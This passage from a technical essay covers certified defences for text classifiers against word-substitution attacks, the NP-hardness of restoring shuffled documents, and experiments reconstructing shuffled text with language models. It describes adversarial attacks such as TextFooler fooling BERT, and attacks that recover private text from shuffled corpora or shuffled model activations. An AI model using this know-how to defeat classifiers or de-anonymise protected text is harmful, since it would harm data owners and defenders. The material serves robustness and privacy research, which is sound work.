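| BERT, no defence | 92.1% | 10.3% | none reported |
| BERT, SAFER | 93.5% | 9.5% | 87.4% |
| BERT, growth bounds | 92.1% | 90.6% | none reported |

The certified figures and the 88.1% come from Ye and colleagues, and the rest come from the two papers on growth bounds. If all three columns described the same classifier, texts and substitution sets, the figures could only fall from accuracy on unaltered text to accuracy under attack to certified accuracy, apart from rare sampling errors. The true worst-case accuracy would lie between the last two, because an attack can miss altered texts that fool the classifier and a certification method can fail to certify texts that are safe.

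Two rows reverse this order, with certified accuracy higher than accuracy under attack. One is the interval-trained network, and the other is BERT with SAFER, which has 87.4% certified accuracy but only 9.5% accuracy under attack. Bouri and Saoud ran TextFooler with its default settings, so it chose replacements from its own word list rather than the one SAFER's certificates cover. This is the most likely explanation for most of the difference, although the two groups may also have set up the defence differently.

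The 90.6% for BERT with growth bounds is an impressive result against TextFooler. But Bouri and Saoud derive their bounds for convolutional, recurrent and state-space networks (another design that reads text in sequence), not for transformers such as BERT. In their setup, BERT supplies the word vectors for one of these networks. The bounds limit how much that network's output can change when the vectors change, but not how much swapping a word can change the vectors BERT produces.

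### Words and rewritings outside the certificate

A certificate covers only the substitutions that the defender chose to list, so an attacker can still use other words. Ye and colleagues list attacks with unlisted words as future work. Longer lists would cover more attacks but would also contain more words that change the meaning. At the extreme, La Malfa and colleagues certify some words against replacement by any other word. This may be desirable for "the", but if "terrible" is the only verdict in a one-sentence review, the classifier should change its label when "excellent" replaces it.

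Certificates for word-for-word substitution also don't cover insertions and deletions. A certificate can include them by covering every text within a limited edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Zhuoqun Huang, Neil Marchant and colleagues have done this since 2023 with a form of smoothing that deletes random parts of the input before each run. Suppose it deletes each word with probability 0.9. If the attacker has replaced three words, all three disappear in 72.9% of runs, and the remaining words are then distributed as they would be for the original text. The attack can therefore shift each vote share by at most 27.1 percentage points, whatever the new words are.

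This guarantee needs no synonym list, but the classifier has to classify a review from about a tenth of its words. To certify three changes, the leading label must be more than 54 percentage points ahead in the vote. At this deletion rate, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six replaced words. Deleting fewer words leaves the classifier more text but weakens the guarantee further.

A paraphrase usually takes more than six edits. "A charming film with a clever script and a slow middle" could become "Sharp writing and plenty of charm, though it drags halfway through", which expresses the same opinion with few of the same words. A certificate for the first sentence doesn't cover the second, and nobody has a list of all the sentences that mean the same thing.

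## Why restoring the order of a shuffled document is NP-hard

Some publishers of text collections shuffle the sentences so that researchers can study the language without getting the original documents. A proof that unshuffling is NP-hard might suggest that shuffling protects those documents.

### Scoring the joins between sentences

Althaus, Karamanis and Koller defined the task in *Computing Locally Coherent Discourses* (2004). They assign a penalty to each possible opening and to each possible step from one sentence to the next, then look for the order with the lowest total. This is equivalent to maximising adjacency scores. Subtracting each score from a fixed number turns it into a penalty, and because every order of n sentences has n − 1 joins, the fixed number adds the same amount to every order's total.

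A simple cost counts the pairs of neighbouring sentences that mention no person or thing in common. Another, which Mirella Lapata proposed in 2003, is the negative logarithm of the estimated probability that one sentence follows another, so the most probable order has the lowest total cost.

The four sentences about the flood can serve as an example. A is the rain, B the river coming over its bank, C the water at the church steps and D the vicar with the hymn books. Suppose a program gives these invented scores, where the row is the earlier sentence:

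| | then A | then B | then C | then D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | – | 5 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | – | 5 |
| **D** | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

The score of a pair depends on its order, so B followed by C scores 5 but C followed by B scores only 1. The program gives A–C a slightly higher score than A–B, perhaps because both A and C contain "it had".

Greedy search from A always picks the highest-scoring next sentence. It goes to C for 6 points, then to D for 5, and then to B, the only sentence left, for 1. The resulting order, A C D B, scores 12. The best order, A B C D, scores 15, but greedy search misses it because its first step scores 5 instead of 6. Starting with the highest-scoring pair in the table doesn't help, since that pair is A–C.

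### A document that encodes a network

The shortest hardness proof uses the problem of finding a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network that visits every node exactly once. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2023) uses this proof for a program that translates sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning and must put each description's symbols in order. Applied to a document, the proof creates one sentence for each node. Placing one sentence directly before another scores 1 if the network has a link from the first sentence's node to the second's, and 0 otherwise.

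An order of n sentences has n − 1 adjacent pairs, so it scores n − 1 only if each sentence has a link to the next. Such an order is a Hamiltonian path. If the best order scores less, the network has no Hamiltonian path. A fast program that always found the best order would therefore solve the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete.

Although this proof chooses the scores freely, without regard to whether text could produce them, actual sentences can produce the same pattern under the cost that counts adjacent sentences with no shared mention. (This construction is an illustration and comes from neither paper.) Each node of a two-way network becomes a sentence, and each link becomes a character mentioned in the sentences at both its ends. Two sentences then share a character exactly when their nodes are linked, so an order with a total cost of zero is a Hamiltonian path. The path problem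 stays NP-complete when no node has more than three links, so sentences that name at most three characters, such as "Anna, Ben and Carol had lunch", are enough. The document would be strange, because each character would appear exactly twice and nothing else, such as a date, would indicate the order.

### The travelling salesman

Althaus and colleagues prove that ordering sentences is equivalent to the travelling salesman problem. In their version of the problem, the cost of travelling from city X to city Y can differ from the cost of the return trip, just as the adjacency score of two sentences can depend on which comes first.

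A tour returns to its starting city, but a document doesn't return to its first sentence, so the translation turns the tour into a path by splitting any one city into two copies. The first copy keeps all the roads out of the city and becomes the fixed opening of the document. The second keeps all the roads into the city. Any path that starts at the first copy and visits everything must end at the second, because no road leads out of it. For instance, the tour 1–3–2–1 becomes the path 1-out, 3, 2, 1-in, which has the same length. A fast method for ordering sentences would therefore also find the shortest tour quickly.

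The translation from sentences to cities is even simpler. Each sentence becomes a city, and an extra city marks the start. The step from the start to a sentence has the cost of opening the document with that sentence, and returning to the start has zero cost. If the cost of a sentence depends on the two sentences before it, each city stands for a pair such as "B, preceded by A", and the tour must visit exactly one city for each sentence. A document of twenty sentences then needs 400 cities plus the start. This translation allows travelling-salesman software to order a shuffled text, and Althaus and colleagues used it to compute exact optimal orders for short real texts.

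They also conclude that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost within any fixed factor of the lowest unless P = NP. For example, let the cost be the number of joins without a shared mention. If some order costs zero, an algorithm that guarantees at most a thousand times the minimum must find such an order, because a thousand times zero is zero. It would thereby solve the Hamiltonian path problem.

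However, the barrier depends on measuring an order by its costs. If we instead use adjacency scores, none of them negative, a fast algorithm can guarantee at least half of the maximum total. It first gives each sentence a different successor so that the total score is as high as possible, even if the sentences don't form a single sequence. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from 1955, does this quickly. The result is one or more closed loops. Their total score is at least as high as that of the best order, because joining the end of the best order to its beginning is one of the permitted choices. The algorithm then cuts the weakest join in each loop and connects the pieces end to end. Every loop has at least two joins, so the cut loses at most half of the loop's score.

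For the flood sentences, this method finds a single loop, A B C D and back to A, and cutting the worthless join from D to A leaves the best order. The example also shows that how close the greedy order comes to the best one depends on the measure. The greedy order scores 12 points, or 80% of the maximum of 15. If each join's score is subtracted from 6 to give a penalty, the greedy order's total penalty is 6, twice the best order's 3.

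### What dynamic programming saves

Bellman's method for the travelling salesman problem avoids listing every order by discarding most of them early. For each set of sentences that could come first, and each sentence that could end that set, the program records only the highest score. For example, if the first three sentences are A, B and C, ending with C, the order A B C might score 10 and B A C might score 6. Any continuation adds the same amount to both scores because both orders end with C, so the program drops B A C and every longer order that begins with it.

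MathWorld's *Held-Karp Algorithm* puts the table at about n × 2ⁿ entries, and the program computes each entry from at most n others. Twenty sentences therefore take about 4 × 10⁸ steps, while the number of possible orders is almost six billion times larger. Memory becomes a problem before running time does. The table has 21 million entries for twenty sentences but 44 trillion for forty, far more than an ordinary computer can hold.

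Even a long document is easy to restore if it was only mildly shuffled. Suppose that no sentence has moved more than five places. When the program has filled the first hundred positions of the restored text, they must include every sentence from the first 95 positions of the shuffled text and none from beyond position 105. Only the ten sentences in between are uncertain, so the program has to track at most 1,024 sets. For a thousand sentences, the search takes at most about 124 million steps. The running time grows exponentially with how far the sentences moved, rather than with the number of sentences.

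### Judging every pair

Adjacency scores cover only direct neighbours. A program can instead judge, for every pair of sentences, which comes earlier in the document. Twenty sentences give 190 such judgements. The task, known as the linear ordering problem, is to find the order that agrees with as many judgements as possible or, if they are weighted, with those that have the greatest total weight.

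If a program's judgements about which sentence comes first are consistent, sorting the sentences solves the problem. The difficulty comes from loops, for example when the program puts the sentence about the rain before the one about the river, the river before the church steps, and the church steps before the rain. Any order must violate at least one of these judgements. Finding the fewest judgements to discard so that no loop remains is the feedback arc set problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-hard in 1972.

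Suppose a party host wants to turn away as few guests as possible so that no feuding pair remains. This problem is known to be NP-hard, and it can be turned into a sentence-ordering problem. Each guest P becomes two sentences, P₁ and P₂, with the judgement that P₁ comes before P₂. Each feud between P and Q adds the judgements that P₂ comes before Q₁ and that Q₂ comes before P₁. These four judgements form a loop, so no order can satisfy them all. Turning P away corresponds to giving up P's own judgement, which breaks every loop through P. Giving up a feud judgement is never better, because every loop that uses "P₂ before Q₁" also uses "Q₁ before Q₂", so one could give up Q's own judgement instead. The smallest number of judgements to give up therefore equals the smallest number of guests to turn away.

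The same problem arises in *PIG* (2026), a paper on speeding up diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. Choosing a good order would mean solving a linear ordering problem, and *PIG* concludes that solving it exactly in every round isn't worthwhile. A random order respects half of the judgements on average. *PIG* cites a result that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed improvement on that, even when some order respects nearly all of the judgements. The result depends on the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven assumption about the difficulty of approximation.

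That limit applies when judgements may be missing for many pairs, but not when a program gives every pair a probability for "before" and a complementary one for "after". Finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard in this case, but Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that polynomial-time algorithms can come as close to it as one likes, with a running time that rises steeply with the required precision.

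Althaus and colleagues describe ordering by all pairs as strictly easier than ordering by neighbours, because an algorithm that William Cohen, Robert Schapire and Yoram Singer published in 1999 always achieves at least half of the optimum for all pairs. The comparison is uneven, because that guarantee applies to the total weight of the judgements an order respects, while the barrier for neighbours applies to costs. When scores are non-negative, the method with the loops also guarantees at least half of the optimum for ordering by neighbours.

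### Earlier proofs about word order

Researchers in machine translation had met the same difficulty with single sentences. Brew (1992), in *Letting the Cat out of the Bag*, studied a method that translates a sentence into an unordered bag of words and then looks for a grammatical order. He proved that finding such an order is NP-complete by encoding a matching problem as a bag of words and a grammar. The matching problem has three groups of people of equal size and a list of acceptable trios, each with one member from every group. The task is to choose trios from the list so that each person is in exactly one. Brew turns each person into a word and each acceptable trio into a grammar rule that allows those three words in a row. A grammatical sentence is then a string of acceptable trios, and the words in the bag can form one only if the matching problem has a solution.

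The proof uses a new grammar for each matching problem, much as the constructions for substitution attacks use a new network for each formula. It therefore does not rule out a separate fast method for each language. However, a closely related task, producing a sentence from an unordered description of its meaning, is NP-complete for at least one fixed grammar.

Extra information can remove the difficulty. *An Efficient Generation Algorithm for Lexicalist MT* describes a polynomial-time method for the kind of translation Brew studied, in which the words come with detailed information from the analysis of the original sentence about how they belong together. A bag of bare words lacks this information.

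Knight (1999), in *Decoding Complexity in Word-Replacement Translation Models*, used a model that scores an English sentence by the probability of each pair of neighbouring words. In his example, each word of "this year, my birthday falls on a Thursday" is a node, as is the sentence boundary, and the links are the word pairs with a probability above zero. An order with a probability above zero is a closed route that visits every node once. If the pairs have different probabilities, finding the most likely order is the travelling salesman problem. His second proof, based on set cover, shows that translation with this model is hard even when word order doesn't matter, because the program must still choose a short set of English words that accounts for all the foreign ones.

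Knight warns that his proofs concern the worst case and that the probabilities of a real language may allow faster methods. He is encouraged that researchers found the shortest tour of more than 13,000 American cities, but notes that they relied on two properties of distances that word order lacks: the distance between two cities is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third city never makes the trip shorter.

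### Riffled strings and other neighbours

"Unshuffling" also names a different problem, in which two strings are mixed like two packs of cards in a riffle shuffle, so that each keeps its internal order. *Unshuffling a Square is NP-Hard* (Buss and Soltys, 2014) proves that deciding whether a given string is a riffle of two identical strings is NP-complete. AABB is one, since it mixes AB with AB, but ABBA isn't. If the two original strings are known, a fast algorithm can check whether they riffle into the given one.

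The proof by Buss and Soltys relies on each half of a riffled string keeping its original order and on the two halves being identical. A shuffled document has neither property, so neither their proof nor the travelling-salesman proof carries over to the other problem.

Riffled text occurs in practice, for instance when a transcript mixes the words of two speakers. *Word-Level Text Unmixing via Evidence-Preserving Ownership Routing with Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "the the volcano erupts chef cooks", which a program should separate into "the volcano erupts" and "the chef cooks". Separating it into "the volcano cooks" and "the erupts chef" would also satisfy every formal rule of the task, and only the meaning shows that this answer is wrong.

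A third problem starts from a record of which words occur near each other. If the record lists every pair of directly adjacent words and how often each pair occurs, rebuilding a text that fits is easy, because it only requires finding a route through the words that uses each pair as often as the record lists it. *Sequence graphs realizations and ambiguity in language models* (2024) shows that the task becomes NP-hard when the record covers stretches of three or more words. The proof again starts from the Hamiltonian path problem.

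### The best-scoring order and the true one

A reader of a shuffled document needs the author's order, which may not be the one that scores highest. Suppose the program had given C followed by B a score of 9 instead of 1. The order A C B D would then score 16, and the true order would still score 15. A perfect search would therefore return the wrong order, with water on the church steps before the river has overflowed.

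Real scoring models make such errors. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) shuffled the words of 2,416 newspaper sentences and searched for the orders to which GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, assigns the highest probability. The orders it found had an average negative log-likelihood of 5.19 per word, where lower means more probable, compared with 5.22 for the original sentences. Yet they scored only 50 out of 100 against the originals on BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. A perfect search could only have widened the gap in likelihood, so by then the obstacle to recovery was the model's scoring and not the difficulty of the search.

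Ties are another reason why the optimum may not identify the original. Althaus and colleagues ordered a museum text of fifteen units about a French cabinet to minimize the number of joins without a shared mention. Their program printed an order with two such joins, but many other orders also had two. Some of these may read just as well. In a description of an object, it often matters little whether the medallion or the drawers come first, so even a careful editor could not tell which order the author chose.

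An order can therefore be safe from recovery even when the computation is easy. If someone shuffles a list of ten unrelated facts, every adjacency score may be the same. Every order then ties for the best score, so finding a best-scoring order is trivial, but the chance that it is the original is 1 in 3,628,800. Neither a faster computer nor a proof that P = NP would improve that chance.

Conversely, an order can be easy to recover even though maximising the score is NP-hard. "On Sunday" and "By Monday evening" show the order of two of the flood sentences without any adjacency scores, and the dates in a diary or the numbered steps of a recipe can show the order of a whole document. An attacker who sorts by those clues does not have to solve the hard problem. The attacker also does not need every sentence in the right place. If the program restores a contract except for two swapped neighbouring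 clauses, its score may fall short of the optimum, but the reader still learns what the parties agreed.

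## How well shuffled text is restored in practice

Experiments on real text show whether the scoring of possible orders or the search for the best one fails first. The hardness proofs concern only the search.

### Exact solutions for short documents

Althaus and colleagues followed their hardness proof with an integer program that finds the best order and proves that no other order scores better. It is the same kind of program that found the smallest attacks on a small classifier. Each possible join between two sentences gets a variable, which is 1 if the order uses that join and 0 otherwise. Every sentence must have one predecessor and one successor, and an artificial start closes the order into a loop. Every group of sentences must also have a join that leads out of it, since the solver could otherwise return several separate loops.

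Twenty sentences form more than a million groups, so the program begins with a few of these rules and adds another only when a solution breaks it. It also lets the variables take fractional values at first, which makes the problem quick to solve. No real order can have a lower objective value than the solution to this version. If all the values are whole numbers, the program has found the best order. If not, it picks a fractional variable, tries both 0 and 1, and drops any branch that cannot beat the best order found so far.

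Althaus and colleagues tested the program on twelve newspaper texts of 4 to 13 units (a unit is a sentence or clause), two museum descriptions of 10 and 15 units, and tables of random costs. These are some of the running times in seconds, on a desktop processor of the time:

| Text | Units | Earlier units that affect a join's cost | Free solver | Commercial solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest newspaper text | 13 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
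| Museum text on a cabinet | 15 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Random costs | 100 | 1 | 6.17 | 1.97 |
| Museum text on a cabinet | 15 | 2 | 0.39–0.40 | 0.28–1.12 |
| Random costs | 15 | 2 | 35.1 | 5.79 |
| Random costs | 20 | 2 | none reported | 115.8 |

Trying every order of twenty units would take 77 years at a billion orders per second, but when only neighbouring units matter, the solver takes less than a tenth of a second.

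The museum text was also much easier to order than random tables of join scores for texts of the same length. When two earlier units affected each join, the free solver took 0.4 seconds on the museum text and an average of 35 seconds on the random tables. Althaus and colleagues explain that the fractional solutions gave tight bounds on the real texts, so the program had few branches to explore.

They timed the program but did not compare its sentence orders with the original ones. The one order they print, for the cabinet, is almost certainly not what the museum wrote. It puts a sentence about "another medallion", which shows Louis XIV "a few years later", directly before the sentence that introduces the first medallion. Both sentences mention the king, so the program gives no penalty for placing them together.

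### Sorting with unreliable judgements

When a program judges which sentence in every pair comes first, the hard cases are those where the judgements contradict each other in an elaborate pattern, which random errors seldom produce. Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel formalised this in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (2008). They assume that a true order exists and that each judgement is right with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. They also assume that errors are independent and that asking about the same pair again returns the same answer. Under these assumptions, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the most likely order with high probability.

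That order is also close to the true one. The largest distance between an item's place and its true place grows only logarithmically with the number of items, and the average distance doesn't grow.

Suppose a document has a hundred sentences, and each judgement of which of two sentences comes first is right 70% of the time. The tenth sentence precedes ninety others and follows nine, so it should be judged the earlier one in about 66 of its 99 comparisons. The sixtieth should be judged earlier in about 46. Chance typically shifts each count by four or five, so sorting the sentences by this count will almost always put these two in the right order.

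Only the direct judgement between two neighbouring sentences can settle their order, because comparisons with the rest of the document don't distinguish them. In a hundred-sentence document, for example, the tenth and eleventh sentences both come after the first nine and before the last 89. If the judgement between them is wrong, the order with the two swapped violates one fewer judgement than the true order. The best-scoring order can therefore be the true one only if every neighbouring pair was judged correctly. If judgements are right 95% of the time, this happens for 38% of twenty-sentence documents and 0.6% of hundred-sentence documents. Even a perfect search will therefore almost always leave small mistakes in a long document.

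Text violates the assumption that errors are independent. If a program mistakes the sentence about the vicar with the hymn books for the opening of the flood story, it misjudges all three pairs that include that sentence. If errors were independent and each had a probability of 10%, this would happen once in a thousand cases. Some pairs also contain no clue to their order, so the program has to guess at random, which violates the other assumption.

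These departures don't necessarily make the search harder. The three wrong judgements about the vicar are consistent with one another, so sorting is as easy as before but gives the wrong order. However, the theorem no longer guarantees that the errors will cancel out. Its running time is polynomial, but the exponent rises steeply as the accuracy of the judgements approaches that of a coin toss. For text, the theorem explains why typical cases can be easy but doesn't prove that they are.

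### Measuring a restored order

Prabhumoye, Salakhutdinov and Black (2020), in *Topological Sort for Sentence Ordering*, use several measures, of which two are common in this field. The exact-match rate is the share of documents in which every sentence is in its original place. Kendall's tau counts pairs instead:

τ = 1 − 2I / (n(n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of sentences and I is the number of pairs in the wrong relative order. The original order scores 1, the reverse order scores −1, and random orders average 0. For the flood story, the greedy order A C D B has two of six pairs wrong, so its tau is 0.33.

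For a document of twenty sentences, three simple errors show how far the measures can diverge. None of them counts as an exact match:

| Error | Kendall's tau | Sentences in the right position | Original joins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two middle neighbours swapped | 0.99 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 19 |
| Last sentence moved to the front | 0.80 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 19 |
| Second half placed before the first | −0.05 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 19 |

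The last of these texts has a tau no better than a random order's, yet anyone could read it and could correct it by cutting it in one place and swapping the two parts. A low tau is therefore weak evidence that a stranger could learn little from a restored document, and a failed exact match is almost no evidence of this.

### Words within a sentence

The simplest way to restore shuffled words is to have a language model build the sentence from left to right. Schmaltz and colleagues did this with beam search, which keeps only the best partial sentences at each step. On newspaper sentences, keeping 512 partial sentences instead of one raised the BLEU score, which measures runs of words shared with the original on a scale of 0 to 100, from 15.4 to 38.0. A partial sentence can get a high probability just because it uses the common words first and leaves the rare ones for later, so they also tried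 adding an estimate of how probable the remaining words were. This raised the scores to 25.0 with one partial sentence and 42.5 with 512. With more training text, their best model reached 44.5 on the test sentences, and 65.8 when simple noun phrases were left intact.

Whitammer and colleagues start from a random order of the whole sentence instead. Their method, IBIS, cuts the sentence in three to five places, rearranges the pieces and keeps the result if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. It evaluated about 27,700 candidates per sentence, out of up to 2.6 × 10²² possible orders for a sentence of average length (23 words). It reached a BLEU score of 50 with GPT-2 Small, compared with 47.1 for a beam search that took about as long. Larger versions of GPT-2 raised IBIS's score to at most 54.6.

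Length matters far more than the choice of search method. These are the BLEU scores of IBIS on sentences without punctuation:

| Words | Yelp reviews | Wikipedia | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 81.5 | 77.4 | 75.0 |
| 10–19 | 69.5 | 67.4 | 51.6 |
| 20–29 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| 30–39 | 35.7 | 38.8 | 27.2 |
| 40–49 | 24.7 | 31.4 | 23.1 |

Three people compared 250 of the Wikipedia sentences with their reconstructions. The program had restored 47 of them exactly, and for sentences shorter than twenty words, more than half of the reconstructions had the same or a similar meaning. But the errors can be serious. When the program reconstructed a sentence about an essay by Mao that developed a thesis of Marx and Lenin, the result was grammatical but falsely described an essay by Marx and Lenin that developed a thesis of Mao's.

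Surrounding text makes shuffled text much easier to restore. When GPT-2 Small had the preceding text in order and only the last seven tokens (words or word pieces) were shuffled, it ranked the true order first among all 5,040 possible orders in 83% of cases. However, the test passages came from a recreation of GPT-2's training data, so the model may have memorized some of them.

A more recent experiment gives lower figures because its models had not learned English first. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models could still recover English. They took GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained only on scrambled text, then trained them further on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and original sentences. When sentences were fully shuffled, the models restored the exact original about 23% of the time in transcribed speech, where sentences averaged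 12 words, and 1% of the time in books, where they averaged 47.

When words were shuffled only within groups of three, the book sentences were easier to restore than the speech, with exact-match rates of 25% and 17%. Sixteen groups of three allow at most 2.8 × 10¹² orders, compared with 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ for 47 freely shuffled words, and each group stays next to its original neighbours. An attacker would use a model that knows English, so these rates are weak evidence of what attackers can do now. The difference between the two kinds of shuffling is more likely to hold for such a model.

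### Sentences within a paragraph

Prabhumoye and colleagues trained BERT to judge which of two sentences comes first, then applied a standard sorting method to the judgements for all pairs. If the judgements form a loop, the method breaks it at an arbitrary point, without searching for the fewest judgements to discard, which is an NP-hard problem.

*Non-Autoregressive Sentence Ordering* (Bin, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a main design in which a network estimates how well each sentence fits each position in the document, instead of scoring pairs of sentences. The program puts the best-fitting sentence in its position, removes both from consideration, and repeats. Finding the arrangement with the highest total fit would also be easy, because this is a matching problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves quickly. The travelling salesman problem is hard because it scores joins, so a program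 that scores positions avoids that difficulty.

Their strongest version uses BART, a 2019 language model whose training included putting shuffled sentences back in order. The table compares it with the sorting method:

| Texts | Sorting: exact match | Sorting: tau | Positions with BART: exact match | Positions with BART: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics abstracts | 50.8% | 0.83 | 73.9% | 0.93 |
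| Machine learning abstracts (NIPS) | 32.6% | 0.81 | 61.2% | 0.92 |
| Five-sentence picture stories | 20.3% | 0.60 | 55.6% | 0.87 |
| Research grant abstracts (NSF) | 10.4% | 0.66 | 30.6% | 0.77 |
| Five-sentence everyday stories | none reported | none reported | 89.1% | 0.97 |

The sorting method has a higher tau on the grant abstracts than on the picture stories, but only half the exact-match rate. The grant abstracts are longer, so there are more chances for a mistake. On NIPS abstracts of more than ten sentences, the method had a tau of 0.74 but restored none exactly. Across all NIPS abstracts, it placed 98% of the sentences within three positions of their correct ones, which resembles the small displacements of noisy sorting.

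The tau values for the sorting method may be too high. By the paper's definitions, tau is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one. Prabhumoye and colleagues report a share of 78.4% for the picture stories, which implies a tau of 0.57 rather than the reported 0.60. For the grant abstracts, the reported share of 69.6% would imply 0.39 rather than 0.66. Averaging over documents of different lengths might explain part of the gap for the abstracts, but not the gap for the picture stories, which all have five sentences.

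Readers also do not always prefer the original order. Prabhumoye and colleagues had ten judges compare different orders of the picture stories. The judges preferred the original to the program's order in 54% of comparisons, preferred the program's in 26% and had no preference in 20%.

BERT and BART are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a large current model would very likely restore short paragraphs better. The gain between 2020 and 2023 came from better judgement of the sentences, and neither method needed a powerful search.

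### Passages of a book

In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) test language models on longer material. One task is to restore the order of consecutive passages from a book after they have been shuffled. The books come from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright works. The paper's worked example uses fifty passages from the novel *Flatland*. The typical number of passages ranges from 12 to 116 across the test sets, and a passage has about 580 characters, or roughly a hundred words.

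Even after training on 20,000 examples of the task, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, has a reported tau that approaches zero, the level of a random order.

NP-hardness probably doesn't explain this failure. Singhal and colleagues rate the task as quadratic, because a perfect judge of whether two passages are neighbours would only have to check every pair, or 6,670 pairs for 116 passages. Following the neighbours from one end of the text to the other then gives the order. With imperfect judgements the search is harder in theory, but the program by Althaus and colleagues found the best order of a hundred items in seconds. The small model has to read all the passages at once and write out the whole order, with no separate search. Its failure therefore doesn't show what a larger model could do, or what a program could do by combining the model's pairwise judgements with an exact solver.

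For a published book, an attacker may not need any of this. Anyone who recognises *Flatland* can look up the order in another copy.

### Shuffled and counted corpora

Some text collections, including the Leipzig Corpora Collection, which draws on newspapers and websites, offer their sentences in random order. HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities, publishes how many times each word occurs on each page of its books, including books still under copyright.

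Shuffling sentences does little for privacy because each sentence stays intact. "Mrs Hale of Mill Lane was treated for epilepsy in March" reveals the same thing wherever it appears. Much of the content remains even when the words are shuffled. In an experiment by Whitammer and colleagues, BERT identified the sentiment of 91.9% of film-review snippets in their normal form, 80.7% with the words in random order, and 86.0% after IBIS had guessed the order of the shuffled words.

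Even when documents are reduced to word counts, a large collection of them retains traces of word order. For example, if pages that contain "Francisco" nearly always contain "San" at least as often, but "San" also occurs without "Francisco", this suggests that "Francisco" depends on "San". In *Learning Bigrams from Unigrams* (2008), Xiaojin Zhu, Andrew Goldberg and colleagues used such traces to learn a bigram model, which gives the probability of each word after each other word. They started with a rough guess at these probabilities and worked out which orders of each document's words were likely under it. They then re-estimated the probabilities from those orders and repeated the process.

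On seven text collections, the resulting models predicted new text better than word frequencies alone, and not much worse than bigram models trained on the ordered documents. They also helped put the words of documents back in order. Zhu and colleagues pointed out the risk for search indexes, which may keep a file's word counts after the owner has deleted or encrypted the file. Nathanael Fillmore, Goldberg and Zhu later rebuilt short documents from such indexes.

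Some schemes for using language models privately also rely on shuffling. The company that runs the model for a customer sees the model's internal numbers only in shuffled order, which is meant to hide the customer's text. In 2025, Rahul Thomas, Arka Pal and colleagues reported that they could recover the original text from these shuffled numbers almost perfectly.

### Lost information and computing cost

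Shuffling can protect a text in two ways. The shuffled text may no longer contain enough information to determine the original order, as with a list of unrelated facts. Or it may contain enough, but recovering the order takes too long, so the protection lasts only until someone finds a better algorithm or buys more machines.

The missing information can be counted in bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twelve different words have 479 million possible orders, so identifying the right one takes about 29 bits, or 2.4 per word. A page of 300 different words would need about 2,040 bits, or 6.8 per word (repeated words reduce this somewhat). Grammar and meaning have to supply these bits. The bits needed per word grow with the length of the page, but the clues a word gives about its neighbours probably don't grow much, so beyond some length many orders will make equally good sense.

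Shuffling a text's sentences loses far less information than reducing the text to word counts. Restoring the order of a thousand sentences takes about 8.5 bits of information per sentence, and a twenty-word sentence can contain names, pronouns and dates that connect it to its neighbours. A novel released as shuffled sentences is therefore much easier to reconstruct than one released as a single list of word counts, even though finding the best order is NP-hard in both cases.

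The experiments with IBIS help distinguish the two kinds of protection. For sentences of 40 to 49 words from scientific abstracts, the orders it found were more probable under GPT-2 than the originals, with a perplexity (a measure of improbability) about 18% lower. Searching harder for probable orders would mostly not have helped restore those sentences. For Wikipedia sentences of the same length, the perplexity was 7% higher than that of the originals, so the search had often failed to find the most probable order. The computation required can therefore be a real obstacle for long sentences, although an attacker could use a much stronger model than GPT-2 Small and a more thorough search.

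The amount of computation required can also protect a large collection, whether or not restoring the text is NP-hard. If a publisher shuffles together ten million sentences from many documents, an attacker who judges every pair has to make about 50 trillion judgements, which takes a year and seven months at a million per second. But the work grows only with the square of the number of sentences. A hundred machines would finish within a week, and a fast filter on names and topics could rule out most pairs beforehand.

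A publisher who wants lasting protection has to remove information. Google publishes counts of word sequences, up to five words long, from scanned books. Anyone with a complete list could join overlapping sequences and rebuild long stretches of a book. Google therefore leaves out every sequence that occurs fewer than forty times in the whole collection, which removes most of the sequences needed to do this.

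## Defences that only make the attacker's search harder

Some defences for text classifiers reduce the number of allowed rewritings that get the wrong label. Others leave those rewritings in place but make them harder to find, so these defences protect the classifier only until an attacker searches longer or better. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that it is hard to tell which of the two a defence has achieved, because both make attacks fail more often in tests.

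### Removing fooling texts

The most direct method gives synonyms the same code. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) put an encoder in front of the classifier that replaces each word with the most common word in its group of near-synonyms. If "charming", "quaint" and "twee" form a group, the classifier receives "charming" for all three. Swapping one for another does not change the classifier's input, so no search can find a swap within the group that fools it.

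With BERT on IMDB reviews, the encoder lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 92.3% to 89.5%. Accuracy under three attacks, which had been between 24.5% and 40.7%, rose to 89.3%. A convolutional network did less well, with 66.4% to 71.8% under attack. One likely reason is that similarity between words isn't transitive. "Charming" may be close to "quaint" and "quaint" to "antique", but "charming" is not close to "antique". The encoder therefore has to separate some similar words, and an attacker can still swap those. Wang and colleagues built the encoder and the attackers' word lists from the same word vectors, so the results don't show how the defence copes with other words.

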